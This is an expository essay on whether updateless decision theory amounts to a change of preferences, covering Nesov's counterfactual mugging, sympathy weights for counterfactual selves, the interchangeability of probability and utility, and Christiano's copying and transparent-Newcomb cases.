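# Whether updateless policy selection is a disguised change of preferences

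## Updating, policies and the bet on which they disagree

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, company or computer program, should choose when it is unsure what will come of each option. Most versions have the agent pick the act that looks best given everything it has observed. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai (2009) proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, has the agent follow the plan that looked best before it had observed anything. The two approaches usually lead to the same act. When they differ, the updateless agent may give something up for a gain it would have received only if events had turned out otherwise.

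Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such an agent reasons in an unusual way about ordinary preferences, or reasons in the usual way but has an unusual preference that things go well for versions of itself that might have existed. If the second view is right, committing to a plan may be the same as changing one's own goals.

### Where the two methods agree

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible worlds (complete ways things might be) before it observes anything. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed, so that worlds the observation excludes get probability zero. A policy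 is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation.

An updating agent first updates on its observation and then takes the act with the highest expected utility. An updateless agent works out which policy has the highest expected utility under its prior, and does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. Its acts can still depend on evidence, since a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations and a good one generally does. But it keeps every world in the calculation, including those its observation rules out.

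Take someone going for a walk who thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and who owns a barometer. The barometer reads low on 80% of rainy days and on 20% of dry ones. A dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10 to the walker, a soaking is worth 0, and carrying the umbrella is worth 6 in any weather. An updating walker who sees a low reading raises the probability of rain to 0.8. Leaving the umbrella at home is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the walker carries it. After a high reading the probability of rain is 0.2, leaving the umbrella is worth 8, and the walker leaves it. An updateless walker compares whole policies, of which there are four:

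| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | 6 |
| Never carry it | 5 |
| Carry it on a low reading, leave it on a high one | 7 |
| Leave it on a low reading, carry it on a high one | 4 |

The best policy prescribes exactly what the updating walker does. This holds well beyond umbrellas, because the expected utility of a policy ordinarily splits into one piece for each observation *o*:

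EU(policy) = Σ P(*o*) × EU(the act prescribed for *o*, conditional on *o*)

The act prescribed for a low reading appears only in the piece of the sum for low readings. The agent can therefore maximize the whole sum by maximizing each piece separately, which is equivalent to updating and then choosing. This argument requires that what the agent would do after one observation affects neither its payoffs after another nor how probable the observations are.

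Dai gave a case of the same kind, in which an urn holds five red and five white balls and a program must state the probability of red before each draw, earning a logarithmic score for accuracy. Dai's program chooses a rule for turning the draws so far into a prediction, rather than updating on each draw. It chooses the rule with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. That rule is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is also the answer updating gives.

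Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent choosing among policies can always choose the policy of acting on its updated probabilities, whereas an agent that updates first cannot always act as the best policy requires. Judged by the prior, then, policy choice never does worse. This is true almost by definition, and it leaves open whether the prior is still the right standard once the agent knows more.

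### Counterfactual mugging

The two methods disagree on a bet from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor called Omega is completely honest and can work out what a person would do in situations that never arise. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the person for $100. On heads, it pays the person $10,000, but only if it predicts that they would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega now appears, explains all this, and reports that the coin came up tails.

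Heads leaves the person nothing to decide, so only two policies matter: pay on tails, or refuse. Let utility equal dollars. Under the prior, paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = +$4,950

and refusing is worth $0. Once the person knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. The updateless agent pays and the updating agent refuses. They do not dispute the arithmetic, the fairness of the coin or the fact that it landed tails. The bet breaks the rule that made the walker's two methods agree, because the act on tails fixes the payoff on heads.

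Nesov ruled out three easy reasons to pay. The coin is deterministic, so the payer cannot reason that copies of them in other branches of the universe saw heads and collected the money. Omega will never come back, so the payer has no reputation to protect. The person also learns of the game only after the toss, so whether they pay depends only on their own reasoning. With earlier notice, they could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if they ever refused Omega, which would have made paying the $100 cheaper for anyone.

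The bet does not need a perfect predictor. Dai, who wrote it out as a short computer program, required only that a disposition to pay make the prediction of payment more likely by a large enough margin. With these stakes the margin is small. If Omega rewards people who would pay with probability *q*, and people who would refuse with probability *r*, then paying is the better policy whenever

½ × $10,000 × (*q* − *r*) > ½ × $100

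that is, whenever *q* exceeds *r* by more than one percentage point.

Which policy is better depends heavily on the prior. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would *refuse* Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega. The policy of paying is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so refusing is better once *p* passes roughly one third. An updateless agent with such a prior would refuse Omega even when certain that it had met Omega and not No-mega. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents and is broadly sympathetic to the updateless view, counts this dependence as a real drawback in *Coherent Care*. An updating agent needs only its present probabilities, but an updateless agent also needs a prior, and it is unclear what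 a real agent's prior is or which mathematical truths it should already include.

The structure also does not depend on an uncanny predictor. Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that they regard as equivalent to Nesov's bet. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it or keep it hidden. Suppose that she does better the less her opponent suspects a high card. If she draws a low card, she gains by showing it. But if her policy is to show low cards, an opponent with a fair idea of how she plays can infer that a hidden card is high. The good policy may therefore be to hide every card, even though when she draws low, she gives up the gain from showing it for the sake of a hand she was not dealt.

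### What updateless decision theory prescribes

Dai built the theory from ideas then being discussed on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. One influence was Eliezer Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", which Yudkowsky had discussed there but not yet published. Soares and Fallenstein also name forerunners in philosophy, including David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing policies rather than single acts.

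Dai asked the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm receives a string of data containing all its memories and perceptions, and must return an output. It also has a list of programs "that it cares about", each a candidate description of the universe, and a utility function over the ways those programs might run. For each possible output, it estimates how all the programs would run if it returned that output on that input, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never sets a program's probability to zero and rescales the rest. A program makes no difference to the comparison if it never presents the algorithm with this input and how it runs does not depend on the output. In Nesov's bet, the world in which the coin landed heads still affects the comparison, because what happens there depends on what the algorithm returns on tails.

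In this first version the algorithm weighed one output at a time, and it could fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose that an agent sees a coin land and chooses between $10 and $20, but receives nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. An agent that expects its counterfactual self to take $10 will take $10 too. Dai repaired the fault in 2010 by having the algorithm choose a complete policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the repaired procedure formally. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

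EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*)

where *E* ranges over the possible histories of the world, U(*E*) is the utility of a history and M(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the agent implements *f*. The algorithm finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest total, and on receiving an input *X* it returns *f*\*(*X*). The calculation that selects *f*\* does not use *X* at all. This presupposes, as Demski and Garrabrant caution, an earlier standpoint from which the agent could have foreseen every situation it might meet.

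The theory has two established rivals, and in both the agent ordinarily updates before it chooses. One of them, causal decision theory, ranks acts by what they would bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities of outcomes depend on the act, and causal decision theory takes this dependence to be causal and not merely evidential. An agent that follows it therefore defects in a one-off prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, because its move has no causal influence on the copy's.

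Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent performs them. If the copy is certain to make the same move, the agent's cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate, so an evidential agent cooperates.

Both theories recommend refusing Omega on tails, because paying then neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one. The usual discussion sets aside the possibility that the agent is a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. An agent that took this seriously could have ordinary reasons to pay. Before the toss, an evidential agent would favour a commitment to pay, and so would a causal agent if the commitment came early enough to influence Omega's prediction.

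### Dynamic inconsistency and its remedies

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it wants in advance to do something that it won't want to do when the time comes. The usual examples involve impatience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who always plans to save for retirement but, as each chance to save comes near, prefers one more small indulgence. The worker's preference reverses merely because a reward is closer. In Nesov's bet, even a perfectly patient agent can reverse its preference, because it has learned something new.

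Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the same entry recounts, resembles the bet more closely. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the following afternoon. The money is in the bank, or not, hours before the time for drinking, so by the afternoon drinking brings only a day of illness. A person who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention. As with Omega, the reward depends on being someone who would go through with the act, and the act itself only makes that person worse off. But the toxin drinker who goes through with it has already been paid, whereas the person who pays Omega has received nothing and never will.

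An agent can remedy dynamic inconsistency by binding itself to a policy. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The worker can join a savings scheme that penalises withdrawals, and the contract that Nesov ruled out would have worked the same way. These devices remove an option or attach a penalty to it, without changing what the agent cares about. Some philosophers think that a rational agent can often do without them, because having adopted a good plan is itself a reason to carry it out. They call this resolute choice.

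The other remedy is for the agent to change what it wants. If, before the toss, it could make itself care enough about how it would have fared on heads, it would update and then hand over the $100 because that would be the act it liked best. The line between the two remedies is already blurred in the literature on planning. Michael Bratman, a philosopher who defends sticking to plans, has in later work moved away from the idea that resoluteness means acting against one's present preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now suggests that there may be "rational pressure" to change those preferences to fit the plan.

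Some of the disagreement comes from the word "preference", which can mean a ranking of acts or a ranking of outcomes. An updating agent plainly changes its ranking of acts, since before the toss it would rather be someone who pays and afterwards it would rather refuse. It is less clear whether its ranking of outcomes changes too. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a causal agent that would modify itself before being copied so that it cooperates with its copy, but that defects if it reaches the game unmodified. They hold that it acts on "the same set of preferences" throughout and that only its way of evaluating acts changes. Demski, by contrast, allows that an agent may turn Omega down because it wants its utility in the real world and not in some other one, which makes the refusal a matter of what the agent values.

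One can also deny that there is any conflict, because updateless theories say which policy is best and the older theories say which act is best. Demski reports this view and rejects it, arguing that a single agent's decisions ought to share a purpose and not work against one another. Even if the view is correct, a person facing Omega still has to pay or refuse. We would still need to explain whether those who pay on tails differ from those who refuse in their preferences or in their way of choosing.

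## How the same choices can be described in two ways

Two people may both pay Omega $100 for different reasons. One does it to follow the best policy, and the other does it out of concern for their counterfactual self, the version of them that would have existed if the coin had landed heads. With a few lines of algebra, we can translate one description into the other and calculate exactly how much the second person has to care about that self.

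### From the best policy to the best act

Write the total that an updateless agent maximizes as a sum over worlds, where P(*w*) is the prior probability of world *w* and U(*w*, π) is its utility if the agent follows policy π:

EU(π) = Σ P(*w*) U(*w*, π)

Suppose the agent now observes *o*. To find what the best policy prescribes for *o*, hold fixed what it prescribes for every other observation and vary only the act *a* that it prescribes for this one. (That is harmless when the agent has only one decision to make, and less so when it has several.) Assume also that the choice of *a* does not affect whether the agent observes *o*. Some worlds fit the observation and the rest are excluded by it, so the sum has two parts:

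Σ P(*w*) U(*w*, *a*) over worlds that fit *o* + Σ P(*w*) U(*w*, *a*) over excluded worlds

Next, divide everything by P(*o*), the prior probability of the observation. Dividing every act's total by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. For a world that fits *o*, P(*w*)/P(*o*) is simply the conditional probability P(*w* | *o*), which gives:

Σ P(*w* | *o*) U(*w*, *a*) over worlds that fit *o* + Σ [P(*w*)/P(*o*)] U(*w*, *a*) over excluded worlds

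The first part is the updating agent's expected utility, and the second part is the entire difference between the two methods. When the act has no effect in the excluded worlds, as with the umbrella, the second part is the same for every act and so does not affect the comparison.

An updating agent chooses as the updateless one does if we add the second part to its utility function. It gives the excluded worlds probability zero, as any updating agent would, but what would have happened in them still affects how good it considers its own world to be. The factor P(*w*)/P(*o*) is its sympathy weight, the weight it gives to a counterfactual self's payoff relative to its own.

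These weights depend on what the agent has seen. The excluded worlds have a total weight of (1 − P(*o*))/P(*o*). After an observation that had a prior probability of one half, they count as much as the agent's own world, and after a one-in-a-hundred observation they count 99 times as much. Their total weight also grows as the agent learns more. An agent that watches two tosses of a fair coin must give its counterfactual selves a total weight of 1 after the first toss and 3 after the second.

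An agent whose sympathies grow with every surprise sounds unstable partly because we are measuring those sympathies against its own payoff. If we multiply through by P(*o*) again, the same agent has whole-prior preferences, meaning that it still weights every world by its prior probability, including worlds it has ruled out. It values a complete list of outcomes, one for each possible world, and the value of the list does not depend on which world is actual. Learning which world is actual therefore gives it no reason to rank its acts differently.

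Dai's theory allowed such preferences from the start. Dai noted in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that a probability distribution over universes and a utility function for single universes are enough to represent an agent's preferences if what it wants in one candidate universe doesn't depend on what happens in the others. In the general case, the utility function has to apply to lists of histories, one for each universe.

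### How much a payer must care

In Nesov's bet the agent observes tails, and the only excluded world is the one where the coin landed heads. If heads had prior probability *h*, the sympathy weight is *h*/(1 − *h*), the prior odds of heads to tails. Paying is then worth

−$100 + [*h*/(1 − *h*)] × $10,000

and refusing is worth nothing. With a fair coin the weight is 1, so the updating agent must care about its counterfactual self exactly as much as about itself. Paying is worth −$100 + $10,000 = $9,900 to it. That is double the $4,950 in *Counterfactual Mugging*, because we have divided by the one-half probability of tails.

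The weight an updating agent must give its counterfactual self to match an updateless agent's choices depends on the coin's odds. The table compares an updateless agent, an updating agent that uses the required weight, and an updating agent that always uses a weight of 1.

| Prior probability of heads | Required weight | Value of paying under the prior | Value after updating, with the required weight | Value after updating, with a fixed weight of 1 |
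|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | $8,990 | $89,900 | $9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 | $4,950 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | $910 | $1,011 | $9,900 |
| 1/101 | 0.01 | $0 | $0 | $9,900 |
| 0.005 | 0.00503 | −$49.50 | −$49.75 | $9,900 |

In the last row, the updateless agent expects to gain $50 from the reward on heads and lose $99.50 from the payment on tails, so it refuses. The agent with a fixed weight of 1 still pays. The two agents choose differently whenever the prior probability of heads is below 1/101.

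So the payer's concern for its counterfactual selves must follow the odds. Kindness toward them, or even perfect impartiality between them and itself, is not enough. Ordinary affection doesn't depend on the odds in this way. A man does not love his sister less on learning that his parents very nearly had no second child. A payer whose concern resembled ordinary affection would match the updateless agent on a fair coin but pay far too readily on a biased one.

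Nesov's version reveals little about the weight because the reward is 100 times the payment. Anyone who pays on a fair coin has shown only that their weight is above 0.01. If Omega offered $101 on heads instead of $10,000, the updateless agent would still pay, for an expected gain of 50 cents under the prior, but an updating agent would pay only with a weight above 100/101. Someone with a weight of 0.9 would pay in Nesov's version and refuse in this one. By varying the coin and the reward, an experimenter could measure the weight quite closely. If the weight equaled the prior odds every time, no further bet of this form would distinguish the person from an updateless agent.

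### Why choices do not separate probability from value

The standard foundations of decision theory make it difficult to learn from a payer's other choices whether the weight on heads is a probability or a degree of concern. The usual justifications for the theory start from an agent's preferences among acts and derive probabilities and utilities from them. Easwaran (2014) observes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that people often assume the reverse, that the theory starts from given probabilities and utilities and works out which act is best.

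More than one pair of probabilities and utilities can fit the same preferences. An expected utility calculation multiplies the probability of each state of the world by the utilities in that state, so doubling the probability and halving the utilities leaves the product unchanged. The walker with the umbrella gave rain a probability of 0.5, valued carrying the umbrella at 6 in either weather, and valued going without it at 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Suppose a second walker gives rain a probability of 0.8 but cares much more about how dry days go. This walker values carrying the umbrella at 3.75 in rain and 15 in dry weather, and going without it at 0 in rain and 25 in dry weather. Multiplying each utility by the probability of its state gives the same numbers for both walkers, so they make the same choice. They also make the same choice after any barometer reading, if they agree about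 how reliable the barometer is.

Economists call utilities like the second walker's state-dependent, because how much a thing is worth depends on the state of the world. Matolcsi (2026) gives an example in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. Someone offered a choice between $1 if there is no hyperinflation and $10 if there is may take the $1 even if they think hyperinflation quite likely, because $10 would buy very little during hyperinflation. To avoid this problem, Matolcsi imagines bets whose prize is a happy planet appearing somewhere far away, where nothing on Earth affects its value. That works only if we already know that the person values the planet equally in every state, which we cannot learn from the bets themselves.

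State-dependence alone does not turn an agent who refuses to pay into one who pays. After tails, an updating agent gives heads a probability of zero, so no finite utility on heads can affect its choice. The translation in the last two sections therefore had to build the payoff on heads into the utility of the *tails* world. This departs further from ordinary preferences than caring more about fine days than wet ones does.

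Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, in which an agent has preferences only among events, allows a more radical exchange between probability and value. Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* presents this exchange geometrically, developing an idea of Garrabrant's and an earlier observation of Nesov's. Each event has a probability P and a value V, the expected utility given that the event happens. Demski represents the event as an arrow that reaches P units to the right and P × V units up. The slope of the arrow is then V, and the agent prefers events with steeper arrows. If two events cannot both happen, adding their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "one or the other". Rotating the whole picture preserves the order of steepness, and therefore the agent's preferences, as long as no arrow swings past the vertical. But the rotation gives every arrow a new horizontal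 reach and slope, so the events have new probabilities and values.

Demski's example is a traveller at a fork. In Left World, the left path leads somewhere splendid (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). Let the two worlds be equally likely, and let the traveller think it equally likely that they will take either path. A rotation of 30 degrees, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, gives these figures:

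| Event | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | +1.00 | 0.11 | +3.73 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | +0.50 | 0.18 | +1.51 |

The traveller goes left under both descriptions. Before the rotation, going left is worth 0.25 and going right is worth −0.25. Afterwards, they are worth 0.97 and 0.29. The beliefs look quite different, though. Before the rotation, the choice of path tells the traveller nothing about which world they are in. Afterwards, going left makes it about 75% likely that they are in Right World.

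A commenter objected that someone who thinks the path and the world are independent has a definite belief, which the rotation destroys. Demski granted that the new correlation is weird but said it follows from the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. Leonard Savage's axioms, a better-known foundation for expected utility, do not allow the rotation, and Demski thinks ruling it out is a cheat. Even Savage's axioms pick out a single set of probabilities only if we assume that a given prize is worth the same in every state. Exchanges of this sort are routine in finance. Another commenter pointed to the "risk-neutral measure", an adjusted set of probabilities that traders use to price derivatives as though investors did not mind risk.

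One could choose between the two descriptions by convention. In a discussion on LessWrong, a participant who appears to be the economist Robin Hanson accepted that many pairs of probabilities and utilities produce the same choices, and proposed that the probabilities be about the world and the utilities about the agent. Under this convention, a change in an agent's choices is assigned to its utilities if a change in the agent explains it, and to its probabilities if a change in its beliefs about the world does.

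This rule is sensible, but it gives no clear answer for the payer. After tails, the payer and the refuser agree completely about the actual world, which suggests that they differ in their utilities. But the payer's sympathy weight depends on the coin's bias. If the payer learns that heads had a probability of 0.005 rather than 0.5, they will stop paying, even though they have learned only a fact about a coin. By Hanson's rule, that change belongs in the probabilities. Whether the payer counts the heads world at all therefore seems to be a matter of value, and how much they count it a matter of belief.

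### One policy for two principals

In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell show how a policy that never changes can look like a shift in what an agent cares about. Their agent acts for two people, its principals, who have different utility functions and may have different beliefs. The principals want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. According to a theorem by John Harsanyi, the agent should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights, if the principals share the same beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that fixed weights are not generally enough when the beliefs differ.

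In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob in effect bet on the colour, by telling the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and Bob, using his own probabilities, also expects 27.

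A robot that gives Alice's utility a fixed weight *r* and Bob's 1 − *r* cannot carry out this policy. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob everything if *r* is below one third, cuts the cake in half if *r* is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice everything if *r* is above two thirds. At the two boundaries it is indifferent between two of these divisions, but even if it uses the colour to break the tie, it cannot give both principals an expected 27.

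The rule that works multiplies each principal's initial weight by the probability that principal gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, then after a red cake their weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. With a green cake, the scores for Alice and Bob are swapped. A milder disagreement might not affect what the robot does. If Alice had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the three options after a red cake would score 18, 20 and 12, and the robot would cut the cake in half.

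Someone who saw only the red cake and what followed might conclude that the robot had come to care more about Alice. The robot's designers would say it was carrying out the agreement it had been given. A third account follows from a result by Critch and Russell. They prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is the best policy for a single agent that is unsure which principal's picture of the world is correct, and whose utility function is that of whichever principal is right. On this reading, the initial weights are probabilities rather than priorities, and the shift towards Alice is ordinary updating, since the robot starts out 50% confident in Alice's picture and is 90% confident after seeing red.

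The parallel with Nesov's bet is only partial. The robot can update in the usual way and still carry out the policy without caring about excluded worlds, because nothing it does with a red cake affects what anyone receives from a green one. The principals are in a position more like that of the person facing Omega, since once the cake turns out to be red, Bob has lost his bet and would rather have half. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement depends on both principals remaining willing to honour it.

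### Whether there is a further fact

If probability and value are this interchangeable, there may be nothing more to learn about the payer once we know all their choices. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* asked whether caring only about universes in which God exists is the same as being certain that God exists. The two lead to the same choices, since either way the person ignores what happens in every other universe. An updating agent who has seen tails can likewise be described as thinking the heads world is impossible or as not caring about it.

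Dai came close to this position. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers several things that the weights on possible worlds might measure, including beliefs about which world is real and the worlds' own degrees of reality. Dai objected to each that the weights should express total ignorance before any observation, yet every choice of weights seems to build in some information. Because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, Dai leaned towards an interpretation on which all possible worlds are real and the weights express how much one cares about each. If that is right, the prior in the updateless agent's calculation was always a measure of concern, and the translation only changes its scale.

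A critic asked whether, on this view, a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste. Dai replied that rationality still governs what follows from the initial weights, even though it does not determine the weights themselves. People also cannot adopt whichever prior they would find most pleasant, because someone who put all their weight on worlds where wishes come true would be neglecting other worlds they care about.

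Matolcsi reaches a similar view through betting, holding that the bets a person would make are "all there is to say about probabilities". The implied odds can then depend on what the person values. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Suppose that at each waking she chooses between two bets. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the other gives her one if a random draw with a known chance of success comes up. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, she is indifferent between the bets when the draw's chance is 1/3. If repeating the same experience adds nothing, the figure is about 0.38. Matolcsi concludes that in puzzles of this kind we should stop asking for the probability and ask which act to choose. By that standard, an explanation of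 when a payer pays and when they refuse is complete.

This view makes choices the only evidence, and choices are very weak evidence about utility functions, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. If a man pays Omega only on Tuesdays, we can assign utility 1 to histories in which he pays on Tuesdays and refuses on other days, and utility 0 to all others. A commenter under Demski's post objected similarly that a great many utility functions fit any given set of preferences, and that splitting one into two parts and calling one of them "probability" does not make it a probability. Another called the rotation "a cool mathematical trick" and asked why it should be anything more. The same objection applies to the payer. If we could have found a suitable utility function for anyone, finding one for the payer tells us little about why they pay.

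This complaint applies less to the translation than to the Tuesday function. We had to know what the man would do before we could write down the Tuesday function, and it doesn't help us predict what he will do in a different bet. The translation uses one short rule for every bet, with no new parameter to adjust. The rule determines the sympathy weight from the agent's prior and original utility function, and we can use that weight to predict that the agent will pay at odds of one to fifty and refuse at odds of one to two hundred. A simpler hypothesis is that payers care about their counterfactual selves as much as themselves. It predicts that the agent will pay in both cases, and it could turn out to be false.

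But the rule is short because it uses the prior from the updateless description. After seeing tails, an updating agent assigns probability 1 to tails and 0 to heads, whether the coin was fair or heavily biased, so it cannot work out from those probabilities how much to care about its counterfactual self. To set that weight correctly, it has to keep a record of the prior that updating was supposed to replace.

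## The view that updating is what changes preferences

Before the toss, the payer and the refuser would both accept losing $100 on tails in return for gaining $10,000 on heads. After tails, the payer still favours that exchange and the refuser no longer does, so if either of them has changed preferences, it seems to be the refuser. The payer looks like the unusual one when we translate updateless choice into concern for a counterfactual self, because we then treat the payer as someone who updates like an ordinary agent but cares about something extra.

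Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that updating is what changes an agent's preferences. He thinks that most of what people call updateless behaviour is just the behaviour of an agent with consistent preferences, which still cares about worlds that its observations have ruled out, whereas an agent that updates has stopped caring about them.

### Goals that change at midnight

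Christiano starts with a creature that pursues its goals rationally each day, but whose goals change completely at midnight. On Monday it tries to create as much art and beauty as it can, on Tuesday joy and happiness, and on Wednesday something else. Tuesday's creature makes no mistake when it abandons Monday's paintings, and has no special reason to go back to them. But Monday's creature can see the change coming and would prevent it if it could. Christiano thinks that calling this one agent or a series of agents is just a choice of words.

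The creatures of different days might still cooperate. If Monday's creature can predict what Tuesday's will do, it might help prepare Tuesday's projects in the hope of getting something in return. A reader objected that an updating creature on Tuesday already knows how much help it has received, and so gains nothing by giving anything in return. Christiano agreed that such cooperation works only for updateless agents, or for agents unsure whether they exist only in someone else's imagination. Having the same body on both days gives the creature no further reason to help.

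Defenders of updateless theories often compare updating to the impatience of someone who keeps putting off saving, as Abram Demski and Joshua Fox do in *Updateless Decision Theory*. Christiano's creature is a purer case of changing preferences, because its goals change without anything that looks like learning. Christiano still has to show that a person who learns something can be in the same position.

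### The eight o'clock bell

Christiano imagines that at 7 a.m. he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. If someone asks whether he would rather stub his toe in the world where the bell rings or in the silent one, he is indifferent. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would strongly prefer that the version of him in the silent world stub his toe.

The natural reply is that Paul cared about himself all along and has now learned which world is real. Christiano therefore changes the case. Suppose someone duplicates Paul at 7 and takes the copies to different cities, only one of which has a bell that will ring. Until 8, each copy is indifferent about which of them stubs a toe. The copy that hears the bell then cares mostly about its own toe. It has not learned that the other copy is unreal, since both exist and can be hurt.

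One could still say that each copy cared only about itself and was unsure which copy it was. Christiano replies that before the copying, Paul knows there will be two of him and cares about both. By 8:01, the Paul who has heard the bell cares about only one.

A defender of the natural reply might say that Paul was already uncertain before the copying, because he didn't know which copy he would become, but Christiano doubts that there is any such fact to be uncertain about. Greaves takes a similar position on quantum mechanics in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. On Hugh Everett's interpretation, a measurement with several possible results splits the world into branches, and each result occurs on some branch. Greaves argues that an observer who knows this cannot be uncertain about which result she will see, and that she should care about all her future branches.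 The numbers that look like probabilities then measure how much she cares about each one.

The copying case leaves unclear when Paul's preferences change. Christiano places the change somewhere between the copying and the bell. But a new copy that cares only about itself will be indifferent between the two toes just because it does not know which copy it is. When it hears the bell, it learns which toe is its own. On this account, the copying changed Paul's preferences, and the update at 8 only revealed the change.

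Christiano had used another copying case in 2021, at the end of a discussion of a bet on a calculator's answer. A person splits into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each has a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. If the copies are evidential agents who don't yet know which is which, each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. Each therefore expects pressing to leave it $1 poorer if it is A and $2 richer if it is B, an average gain of 50 cents, so both press.

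Once the copies see their letters, nothing depends on B any more. A will press only if a dollar for B is worth more than 50 cents to A, so a selfish A refuses. Christiano thinks it is clear, and not very interesting, why the person would want to prevent this in advance. Any two agents could gain from a commitment to value each other's welfare. A and B are unusually well placed to make one because they start out as the same person and can easily see which terms would be fair.

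### Seeing an empty box

Christiano applies this to a variant of Newcomb's problem in which a person faces two transparent boxes and may take the contents of either or both. The small box contains $1,000. The large box contains $10,000 if a very accurate predictor has predicted that the person would leave the small box alone whatever they saw in the large one. Otherwise, the large box is empty.

There are four policies for the small box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, their expected payoffs are:

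| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Never take the small box | $9,900 |
| Take it only if the large box is empty | $1,090 |
| Take it only if the large box is full | $110 |
| Always take it | $1,100 |

Never taking the small box is the best policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. But if the person looks and finds the large box empty, they will leave with $1,000 if they take the small box and nothing if they don't, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking it.

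According to Christiano, this person is in the same position as the creature at midnight. Before looking, they cared about each possible version of themselves in proportion to its probability. When they see the empty box, they stop caring about the versions who see a full one. They would have paid to prevent this change, just as Monday's creature would have.

Unlike the creature, the person can avoid their change by keeping their eyes shut, because it comes from information rather than the passage of time. An evidential agent who has not looked will leave the small box, because leaving it is good evidence that the large one is full. Not looking doesn't help a causal agent, who reasons that the contents are already fixed and that taking the small box adds $1,000 either way.

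The conflict is sharpest if the predictor works by running detailed simulations. There are then three copies of the person: one simulated with a full box, one simulated with an empty box, and one real. Each sees a box, and none can tell whether it is one of the simulated copies. A selfish copy in front of an empty box has no reason to leave the $1,000. If it is simulated, leaving the money can only benefit someone outside the simulation, whom it no longer cares about. If it is real, taking the money makes it $1,000 richer.

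A reader corrected one detail of Christiano's description, pointing out that a version of the person who sees a full box gets the $10,000 in any case. Leaving the small box when the large one is empty makes such a version more likely to exist but no better off. In Nesov's bet, by contrast, the person's policy affects only what they receive, because the coin determines what they see.

### Altruists and egoists

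So far, the people in Christiano's examples have cared about their own toes and their own money. Suppose instead that Paul is an altruist who would spend any spare dollar on making the world better. When he and his copy are in different cities, he would pay $1 to give his copy $2 both before and after hearing the bell, since the copy would spend the money just as well. An altruistic A would likewise press the button after seeing the letter, because the two copies together end up $1 better off.

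The case of a single city is harder. Once the bell has rung, an altruist might care only about the people in the world where it rang, or might still care about the people who would have existed in the silent world too. Christiano says that people's intuitions differ, and that for many they also depend on whether the ringing was determined by objective chance or by a logical fact that nobody had yet worked out. He thinks we can at least agree that both kinds of mind are possible.

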